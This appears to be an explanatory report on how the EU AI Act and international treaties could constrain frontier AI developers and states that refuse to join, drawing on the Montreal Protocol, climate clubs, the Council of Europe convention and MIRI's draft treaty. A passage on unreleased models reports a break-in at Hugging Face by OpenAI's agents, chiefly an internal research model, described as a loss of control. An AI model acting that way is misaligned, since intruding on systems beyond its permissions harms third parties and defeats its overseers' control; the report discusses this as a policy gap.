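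| Requirement | Can a company meet it only in Europe? |
|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training content | No, because people everywhere can read it |
| Respect copyright when gathering training data | Only by training a second model |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because the results apply to the same model everywhere |
| Reduce the dangers the tests find | Often, by adding filters or limits for European users |
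| Tell people they are talking to a chatbot | Yes, at little cost |

Europe's rules on training and testing are therefore the most likely to benefit people elsewhere. Its rules on safeguards may be less likely to do so, although a company might find it simpler to use the same filters everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that even labels on AI-generated content would spread, because removing them for customers outside Europe could look dishonest.

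Delaying a release in one market costs a company less than building a separate model for it. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its release in the United States and Britain. Such a delay gives a company time to deal with regulators without changing its model for anyone else. But even a short delay matters in a fast-moving industry, because if rivals are about six months behind, a four-month delay uses up most of the time in which the company could have offered Europeans the best model.

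A company's decision to leave the EU altogether would depend on how much it earns there. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press article *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so its maximum fine under the AI Act would be about $6 billion. The table compares that fine with the profit Meta would lose each year by leaving the EU. The EU's shares of Meta's revenue are illustrative, as is the assumption that Meta would lose 40 cents of profit for every dollar of revenue it gave up.

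| EU share of revenue | EU revenue per year | Profit lost per year by leaving | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| 20% | $40 billion | $16 billion | $6 billion |

On these assumptions, if the EU supplies more than 7.5% of Meta's revenue, leaving would cost Meta more than paying the maximum fine every year. Meta would then probably stay, but it might not comply. If it put the chance of a maximum fine at one in ten, its expected fine would be $600 million, and it might ignore a rule that cost more than that to follow. The threat of a recall is harder to ignore, because a company cannot avoid a recall by paying.

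However, Meta can withhold a particular model from Europe instead of complying, and still sell advertisements there. It did this in 2024 with the versions of its Llama model that could process images, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. It gave up only the profit those models would have earned in the EU.

A company that mainly sells AI would give up the European market by withholding its models there. It would save the cost of serving European users but not recover what it spent on training. If serving users costs half of revenue and the EU supplies a fifth of sales, withdrawing would cost the company 10% of its worldwide revenue each year, more than three times the maximum fine. The EU therefore has more leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic than over Meta. It has the least leverage over developers outside the EU that give their models away and have few European assets to seize.

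This leverage is limited by the share of a company's profits that comes from Europe. A company that earns a fifth of its profits there would rather leave than accept a rule that cost it more than a fifth of its worldwide profits. Documentation and testing cost far less than that. A rule against training the company's next model could easily cost more, so the threat of losing the European market probably would not be enough to make companies accept a limit on development.

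### Has the Act changed anything outside Europe?

Before the EU passed its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that other governments would probably adopt parts of it. Chatham House found that few have done so far.

The Act's effect on companies is also hard to separate from other influences. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own policies for testing dangerous models in 2023, before the EU had finished writing the law. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks. An American company that tests a model for such risks today might be following the EU's rules, California's or its own.

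An earlier dispute over privacy is a clearer case. At the end of March 2023, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, then restored it four weeks later. Three days before ChatGPT returned, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of its training data. But it offered only Europeans a new form for objecting to the use of personal data. The timing suggests that one country's regulator had some influence on the product worldwide, though OpenAI may have been planning the setting anyway.

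European law can change what American companies do in Europe. In July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition among large platforms. In September, Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, etailment reports.

### What has American pressure achieved?

The United States has threatened the EU several times over its technology rules. In August 2025, President Trump said he would impose tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. That December, his government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's technology laws, from entering the United States.

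The EU has since weakened or postponed some of its rules, but it is much less clear that these threats were the reason. A package of amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. The rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Chatham House thinks fear of an American backlash contributed to the EU's change of direction. But European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards companies needed were late.

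The choice of which rules to delay also suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. The duties on general-purpose models affect American frontier developers most directly, so the EU would probably have relaxed them first if it were responding mainly to that pressure. Instead, the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. It also fined Google despite the threats.

The Commission also dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI in February 2025, the same week that Vance was in Paris criticising excessive regulation. The timing fits the claim that the Commission gave way to Washington, but industry had long opposed the proposal.

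American export controls had a more visible effect. The US government severely restricted distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got permission to test it only after months of talks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). A European official said this could happen again. Washington may not have meant to obstruct European regulators, but even a company that wants to cooperate with them may need its home government's permission.

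American politics could also make an agreement easier. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for global AI rules, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the Commission, saw cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on such rules, though she expected it to take time.

### What do the companies want?

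A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, so it has reason to prefer rules that slow everyone. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI development should slow down to let safety research catch up. Soares reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea.

Their support does not prove that they would accept strict rules. The leading companies could also benefit from a slowdown that kept newer competitors from catching up, and they can praise an idea without committing to anything until someone drafts the terms. European law cannot give them the common limit they say they want, because a rival could develop a model as fast as it liked and not sell it in Europe. They would need their own government to impose a limit at home and persuade China to do the same.

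Others in the industry have worked against regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws in the US. The group targeted domestic laws, so its campaign is only indirect evidence of how companies would lobby over a treaty. But donors who resist a safety law in one state are unlikely to want their country to accept the same restrictions by treaty.

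On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Meta signed even though it had resisted federal reviews in June. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks its promise risks little more than embarrassment. The United States could still cite it to seek an exemption like the one from the global minimum tax, but its case would be weaker because American tax law, unlike the accord, is binding.

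### Models that never reach the market

Market-access rules give a regulator power over a company only if the company wants to sell in that regulator's market. Frontier developers often use a model themselves long before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A company could also keep its best model in house permanently and use it to design the next one.

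It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company never sells. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. But the Commission says that developers of advanced models must manage the risks from the start of the main training run. This is compatible with the exemption if the company later sells the model, because it must then have assessed the risks during development, but it is harder to reconcile if the company never sells it.

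Pistillo finds several arguments that the Act covers internal use. For example, the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for a company's "own use in the Union". That might cover a model used by OpenAI's staff in a Dublin office, but it would be hard to argue that it covers one used only by staff in San Francisco. Another difficulty is that the definition concerns AI systems, whereas the clause on general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market. An exemption for scientific research might also apply to a model used only to help develop other models.

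The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face shows why this gap matters. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. A Commission spokesman argues that the Act applies even during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament disagree, and want the EU to close the gap. Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after an accident had affected Europe.

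California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The state can require this because those companies have their offices and staff there. The EU has no similar hold on a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only in the United States. The EU could threaten to ban the company's other products, but the AI Act gives it no clear power to do so, and Washington would probably retaliate.

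## Which treaty terms bring reluctant states in, and at what price?

An agreement can limit models that companies never sell abroad only if it includes the governments that can regulate those companies at home, and some of those governments would rather not join. Negotiators can try to change their minds by making membership less burdensome, making refusal less attractive, or asking for less. The willing states usually have to spend money or accept a weaker treaty as a result.

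### How many states must ratify first?

A government that fears restraining itself alone may ratify a treaty that binds nobody until enough others have ratified it. In the original ten-state example, each state loses 2.5 by restraining itself and gains 1 for every state that does so, and only three join. If the treaty instead takes effect only once six have ratified, each of the six gets a net gain of 3.5. If one of them backed out, the treaty would fail and that state would get nothing. The ten states' total gain rises from 22.5 to 45.

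This works only if the states would really give up when too few joined. If one of the six refused, the other five could still get 2.5 each by making a new treaty among themselves. The state that refused would get 5 outside that treaty instead of 3.5 inside the first, so if it expects a second treaty, it has reason to refuse the first.

A demanding threshold also gives individual states a veto, as Kyoto's did for Russia. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states it lists have ratified it, and thirty years later the United States, China, India and several others still have not. A very low threshold, like WAICO's three ratifications, avoids this problem but gives the first members no assurance that important states will join.

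A treaty to limit AI development could hardly avoid a dilemma over ratification. Either the United States or China could block it if it required both to ratify before taking effect, but if it required neither, one might be restrained while the other carried on.

### How the ozone treaty won every country

The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, probably has the best record of any treaty at bringing in reluctant states. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The United States used between a quarter and a third of CFCs, the most important group, so the treaty could have taken effect without it only if nearly every other large consumer had ratified. It took effect on 1 January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Economic Community, which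 together accounted for more than 80% of consumption. By September 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed outside. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Members later stopped importing some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

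The Montreal Protocol also made membership cheaper for poorer countries. Developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals got ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990, members agreed to set up a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

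The trade ban's contribution is disputed. Barrett considers it decisive because it made staying out costly and stopped production from moving to non-members. Members rarely had to use it, as one would expect if the threat worked. South Korea, for example, first expanded its CFC production but joined in 1992. Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules for Chatham House in 1996, attributed its decision to join to the prospect of losing Western markets.

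But some of the most important countries had other reasons to join. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut its CFCs alone. The United States therefore had little incentive to free ride, and it led the negotiations. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was working on substitutes and publicly backed international limits in 1986. China and India made their own CFCs, so a ban on buying them abroad would have hurt them less than it hurt a small importer. They joined only after richer countries had promised them money.

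The trade ban probably mattered most to small importers and to countries that exported refrigerators or electronics. It also reassured the leading countries that they would not lose business by acting. Nothing in the record suggests that the ban could have forced an unwilling United States to join.

The Montreal Protocol is a doubtful model for an AI-limiting agreement that a major developer state has not joined. The American government thought giving up CFCs was worthwhile whatever other countries did, and its industry had substitutes to sell. A government that expects AI to make its country richer and safer does not think the same about limiting AI, and a company that stops building frontier models has no obvious substitute for them.

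Payments can also create bad incentives. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could buy credits from factories in developing countries that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the credits could cost up to €4.7 billion, although capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories seem to have made more refrigerant so they would have more HFC-23 to destroy. A fund that paid countries to abandon AI projects could similarly encourage them to announce projects they never meant to finish.

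### Would a modest tariff be enough?

The economist William Nordhaus tested a more general penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which could join a club or stay out. Members had to charge a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions at home, and they all put the same percentage tariff on every import from non-members, however much carbon its production released. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10%.

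Without a tariff, he found no stable coalition that did much more than its members would have done on their own. With a tariff, participation rose sharply. At a price of $25, a tariff of roughly 2% brought in all the regions. At $50, similar participation required a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not secure wide membership. The penalty therefore has to grow with the treaty's demands, and a sufficiently demanding treaty may need a larger penalty than members are willing to impose.

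The tariff in Nordhaus's model is a more believable threat than many sanctions, because a small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it by raising revenue and lowering the price of their imports. Nordhaus preferred a general tariff to a charge on the carbon in imported goods. Most of a country's emissions come from things it does not export, such as heating and domestic power, so a carbon charge on its exports alone would be too small to persuade it to join.

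But the model assumes that countries facing the tariff do not retaliate. Nordhaus imagined that governments would amend trade law to permit these tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. A major power that refused to join the club would have little reason to accept the amendment.

Retaliation by one large state could stop an agreement from growing. In the version of the ten-state example where each member makes every outsider 0.3 worse off, the agreement grows by itself once it has six members. That changes if one of the ten never joins and makes every state that does 0.9 worse off. Even after eight of the other nine have joined, the last one would get 9 − 2.5 − 0.9 = 5.6 by joining and 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 by staying out. With any harsher retaliation, no number of members would be enough to draw in the next.

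This happened within a year when the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. From January 2012, its carbon market covered all flights to and from European airports, including the parts outside Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, while the US Congress prepared a law to shield American airlines. In November, the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. China and the United States both opposed the charge even though they agreed on very little else in climate policy that year and neither was trying to protect a technology it considered vital to its security.

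### Benefits for members only

Members can also withhold a benefit from outsiders. This may provoke less anger than a new tariff, because it takes away nothing the outsider already has. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and suppliers later agreed to sell nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear sites.

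India stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. In 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the supplier countries exempted India from their export rule, so it could buy reactors and fuel without signing the treaty. The exemption gave other countries reason to think that a large enough holdout might eventually get an agreement's benefits without joining. The United States got such benefits in trade when it negotiated its own beef deal with Japan after leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

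If the United States stayed outside an AI agreement, the members would struggle to offer it anything it lacked, because American companies have most of the chips and the best models. They could still attract smaller countries by offering computing power, training or access to their markets. An agreement without China could offer China much more, but only if the United States was willing to share its technology.

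### Rewards for founders and ways out

Privileges for founders give states a reason to join early, as the extra votes did at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. That reason disappears once the deadline for becoming a founder passes. The privileges may also make it harder to admit a major state years later, because the founders would have to give it some of their power.

An exit clause also helps, by limiting what a government risks when it joins. Suppose a government considering a five-year treaty would gain 2 a year if its rivals complied and lose 4 a year if they cheated, and it puts the chance that they will comply at 60%. If it could not leave, it would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and would refuse to join. If it could leave after a year of cheating, it would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 and would join. It would still join if it had to wait three years to leave, but not four.

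A withdrawal clause also makes every other member less secure. Under the Montreal Protocol, a member can withdraw only after four years of being bound by its obligations, and must then give a year's notice. Those terms were tolerable because no country could gain a decisive advantage by making CFCs in the meantime, but a year is a long time in AI. A short notice period would make the leading countries more willing to sign, but would also let them resume a race more easily, and drafting alone seems unlikely to solve this. Reliable inspections would help more, since a government that could quickly detect cheating would have less to fear from a long commitment.

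### Is it better to ask for less?

If rewards and penalties are not enough to bring reluctant states in, negotiators can weaken the treaty's requirements. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, measures a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance may therefore only show that a treaty is shallow. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. In a later paper, the three argued that a treaty becomes deeper if it starts with the most willing states and admits others gradually than if it includes everyone from the beginning.

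For example, suppose five states would cut a harmful activity by at most 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 units respectively. If all members must make the same cut, it can be no larger than the least willing member accepts, so each less willing state that joins lowers the cut for everyone.

| Members | Cut required of each | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 |
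| 5 | 10 | 50 |

The treaty achieves most with three members. Admitting the fourth and fifth makes it look more successful and almost halves what it achieves.

Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this result depends on giving every member the same obligation. If each of the five states instead makes the largest cut it would accept, all of them can join and their cuts total 150. The Montreal Protocol did something similar by giving developing countries more time. As its membership grew, it also moved from a 50% cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out.

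A practical weakness of Gilligan's solution is that states negotiating their own obligations will claim to be less willing than they are, so a state that would accept a cut of 50 may offer 20. The solution also suits some subjects better than others. Cutting CFCs in one country helps even if another cuts less. But if five states set different limits on the size of AI training runs, a company could move its largest run to the state with the loosest limit. When safety depends on the least careful state, that limit is in effect the treaty's limit, and negotiators again face the trade-off between depth and breadth. Market-access rules and cooperation bodies can accommodate different obligations much more easily.

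### What did the Council of Europe's convention give up?

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, prioritised wide participation in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the negotiations from interviews. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States is only an observer at the Council of Europe and had no vote. Germany, France, the Commission and others considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text that few countries would adopt. They could be flexible because the EU's AI Act would bind their companies in any case.

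The hardest argument was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. President Biden's government could give orders to federal agencies, but Congress had passed no law allowing it to regulate companies' use of AI in general. Javadi writes in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI governance* that the United States might have left the talks if it had not got its way.

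The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), comes close to the American position. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and their contractors. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and can change its declaration at any time.

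Hoxtell calls the convention's provision on companies an opt-in, while Javadi calls it an opt-out. Neither term quite fits, since a state must do something about companies. But the convention does not specify what an appropriate measure must achieve, so a government could probably comply by doing very little. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

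The Americans wanted a stricter convention on national security than the Europeans did. American officials argued that countries with poor human-rights records, such as China, should not be able to join without accepting limits on how their security services used AI. They also thought that democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds. But EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States eventually gave way. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all.

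Washington, the holdout, was therefore responsible for only some of the convention's gaps. It weakened the rules for companies, while European governments weakened the rules on their own conduct.

The convention also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had wanted firm obligations at every stage, but governments feared that such obligations would hold back innovation. If a company trained a much more powerful model and kept it in house, the convention would usually not apply.

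Enforcement is light. Parties must report on what they have done within two years of joining and periodically after that, and set up independent oversight at home. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave at any time, and its departure takes effect three to four months later. The convention forbids all reservations except one for federal states, but governments have little need for reservations because the main obligations are so flexible.

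The convention does little to change what the countries that shaped it do. The EU will carry out its duties towards companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. The United States agreed to rules for public bodies that matched an order President Biden had already issued, which his successor has since revoked. The convention could change more in a small country with no AI law, where it would require the government to set up oversight and give people a way to complain. Hoxtell thinks it may suit such countries well, since it gives them a starting point without heavy administrative costs.

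### Who has joined, and who could?

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty register on Overheid.nl.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| European Union | The EU, on behalf of its 27 members |
| Other Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
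| States outside the Council of Europe (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |

The strategy of seeking broad membership has worked well within Europe. Only four of the Council of Europe's 46 members have not signed its AI convention and are not covered by the EU's signature: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. Outside Europe, the convention has attracted Uruguay and close US partners.

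China cannot sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, because only the Council's members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft it may do so. Any other state has to wait until the convention is in force and then be invited to join, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. A single party could therefore keep China out, although Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state and the Council is courting countries in Africa and Latin America. The concessions in the text were aimed at the United States and do nothing to bring in China, the other major AI developer.

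The American signature may also achieve little. Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump. Yet the concession that secured the signature stays in the convention, and every other party can use it. Ukraine has already declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" on companies, whereas Norway and the EU will apply the convention's principles. Once the convention is in force, amendments need every party's acceptance, so the stricter rule would be hard to restore.

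After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific pact, the remaining members avoided this by suspending several provisions it had demanded. Negotiators of an AI treaty could go further and make a concession expire automatically if the state that asked for it had not ratified by a certain date. That would give the reluctant state a reason to ratify and limit the damage if it did not.

### Is a signature enough?

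The convention is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027.

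Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, he means that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can already say it supports the world's first binding AI treaty, and the text is too flexible to force immediate changes at home. If that reputation is what governments wanted, they have little left to gain by ratifying. They also have something to lose, because once the treaty is in force, a conference of its members would interpret it and monitor how each one carries it out.

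The convention has 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which had already passed a law that meets most of the convention's obligations. Both facts fit his reading. The convention even rewards early ratification. Its conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year, and Hoxtell expects the first members to have a decisive influence on them. Four more governments could have gained that influence by now by ratifying, but they have not.

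But slow ratification is normal. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime opened for signature in November 2001 with the same threshold, and took until July 2004 to enter into force. After slightly more than two years, it had four ratifications, compared with one for the AI convention. The cybercrime convention later became one of the most influential treaties on the internet, and the United States joined in 2006.

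Even that comparison is a little unfair to the AI convention. The first five states to ratify the cybercrime convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania are now in the EU, which has ratified the AI convention for all its members but counts as only one ratification. The states that would normally have brought the AI convention to its threshold are therefore already covered but don't count individually. The next ratifications have to come mostly from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

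At this stage, the record would look much the same whether Jimoh's explanation is right or the delay is ordinary. The difference would begin to show in 2027 and 2028. If Norway, which has already promised to apply the principles to companies, ratifies and several others follow, parliamentary process probably caused the delay. If governments keep signing but the convention still lacks its fifth ratification after four or five years, Jimoh's explanation will look much stronger.

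Signatories must already avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but with obligations this flexible, only an extreme policy would do that.

Unlike the negotiators, Javadi would prefer a strict, binding UN treaty with fewer members, who could then try to extend it to everyone else. He acknowledges that the United States, China and many European countries might refuse to join, as the nuclear powers have refused to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A strict treaty among a few states would still protect the people who live there if it regulated how governments use AI on their own citizens, but a treaty limiting frontier models would bind the states whose participation matters least.

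## How do proposed limits on frontier AI deal with a country that refuses to join?

Several groups have drafted plans for limiting frontier AI that account for countries that refuse to join. The plans differ most in who has to join first. One could start with any group of states whose regulators already agree, another needs the United States and China, and a third is meant to work without either.

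### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed minimum standards and could enforce them. The standards might require licences for very large training runs, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would oversee the companies, so a leading country would not have to show its developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. A small state could ask the organisation to do its monitoring.

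The organisation's members would use their own trade laws to put pressure on uncertified countries, by refusing imports that relied on those countries' AI and refusing to sell them chips. The organisation itself could not punish anyone.

Civil aviation already works much like this. A UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can ban its airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have similar rules, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

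Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states will have begun to regulate at home. A small group could then start the organisation and admit others later. Such a group might also help wider negotiations, because a government that blocked them would know the group could go ahead anyway.

The members could make restricting trade with holdouts a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with one would lose its own certificate. States normally have to coordinate to punish a holdout, but this rule would make punishment the default, and they would have to coordinate to avoid it.

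The rule could also break the agreement up quickly. Suppose a member does 35% of its AI trade with one large market and 25% with the other members. If the large market leaves, the member loses the 35% if it stays certified and the 25% if it leaves too, so it leaves. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few important markets might set off a cascade of exits, which could leave a weaker agreement or none.

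If the United States never joined, members would face the same choice immediately. A country can ban a foreign airline with little disruption because other airlines can fly the same routes. A ban on products that rely on American AI would cover a large share of the world's software, and customs officers would struggle to tell which other goods it covered. Members would probably exempt American products, much as countries exempted American companies from the global minimum tax. The design looks more useful against a smaller country that wanted to attract developers with lax rules.

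It also leaves out AI that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. A state could therefore obey the civilian rules and move its most dangerous project to a military laboratory.

### Starting with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone finds a safe way to build it, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft is written as an agreement between the United States and China because those two countries are so far ahead of the rest. Other states would then join.

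The draft measures training by the number of arithmetical operations it takes, and computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. These are the articles that matter most for holdouts:

| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| III | The United States and China form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can admit others. Each can veto the technical staff's decisions. |
| IV | Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. |
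| V | Members move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared sites. |
| VI | Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. |
| XI | The Council can call for sanctions on a member that breaks the rules. |
| XII | Members may take "Protective Actions" to stop any state, member or not, from developing superintelligence. |
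| XV | A member can leave after 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. |

A country that refused to join would lose its supply of new chips, while members could buy chips and keep running existing AI models under inspection. A non-member could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors could see what it did with them. Scher and colleagues note that members could also cut off this access.

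If a holdout kept working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to announce the purpose of each action, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ended. They could not use these actions to take territory or change a government.

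A single member could decide to attack if it had credible evidence, and the Executive Council would review the action only afterwards. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified. That might worry smaller countries almost as much as the danger the article is meant to prevent.

Members would also promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression, but a non-member under attack would have made no such promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that a rival's training run was one.

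Scher and colleagues cite precedents including sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and sanctions on North Korea. In each case the target was far weaker than the states acting against it, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. No state has used such measures to make the United States or China abandon a technology. If either country refused to join, the draft's last resort would be to attack a nuclear power.

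MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors will want superintelligence too badly for threats to deter them, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to build it. It describes a scenario in which either the American or the Chinese government is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other is worried enough to hesitate. It compares their cooperation to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain and the Soviet Union fighting Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspending their civil war to fight Japan.

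Wartime alliances give some reason to think rivals can cooperate, but not that they would do so early enough. The Soviet Union joined Britain's side only after Germany invaded it, and MIRI concedes that the danger from AI is less clear than an invasion. China's Nationalists and Communists resumed fighting each other soon after Japan's defeat. A halt on AI might have to last through decades when nothing visibly went wrong, and either government could come to doubt that the danger was real.

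MIRI's draft is much more convincing if the holdout is a country other than the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, they would have perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Together, they could also put enormous pressure on a holdout, which would have no superpower to supply it with chips.

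### Starting without either superpower

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that work on AI safety, published a plan in 2025 for countries that cannot compete in the race. They argue that these middle powers would lose even if AI stayed under human control, because whichever superpower won could do what it liked with them. Attaching oneself to a superpower and hoping for the best is, on this view, a poor bet. The plan has five steps:

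1. Middle powers sign a treaty that takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. Any country can escape these measures by accepting limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft.
3. If an outsider's research crosses a line that the treaty defines in advance, all members impose the same penalty at once. The penalties rise from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation.
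4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.
5. As membership grows, staying outside becomes more costly. Eventually one superpower joins, and the other faces isolation unless it follows.

The entry threshold protects the first signatories, but it would be hard to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over 20% of the world's output, but only about 9% of its people. To meet the threshold, they would need India, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have signed the agreement for China's WAICO. The treaty would therefore need countries that have recently moved closer to one of the superpowers it is meant to restrain.

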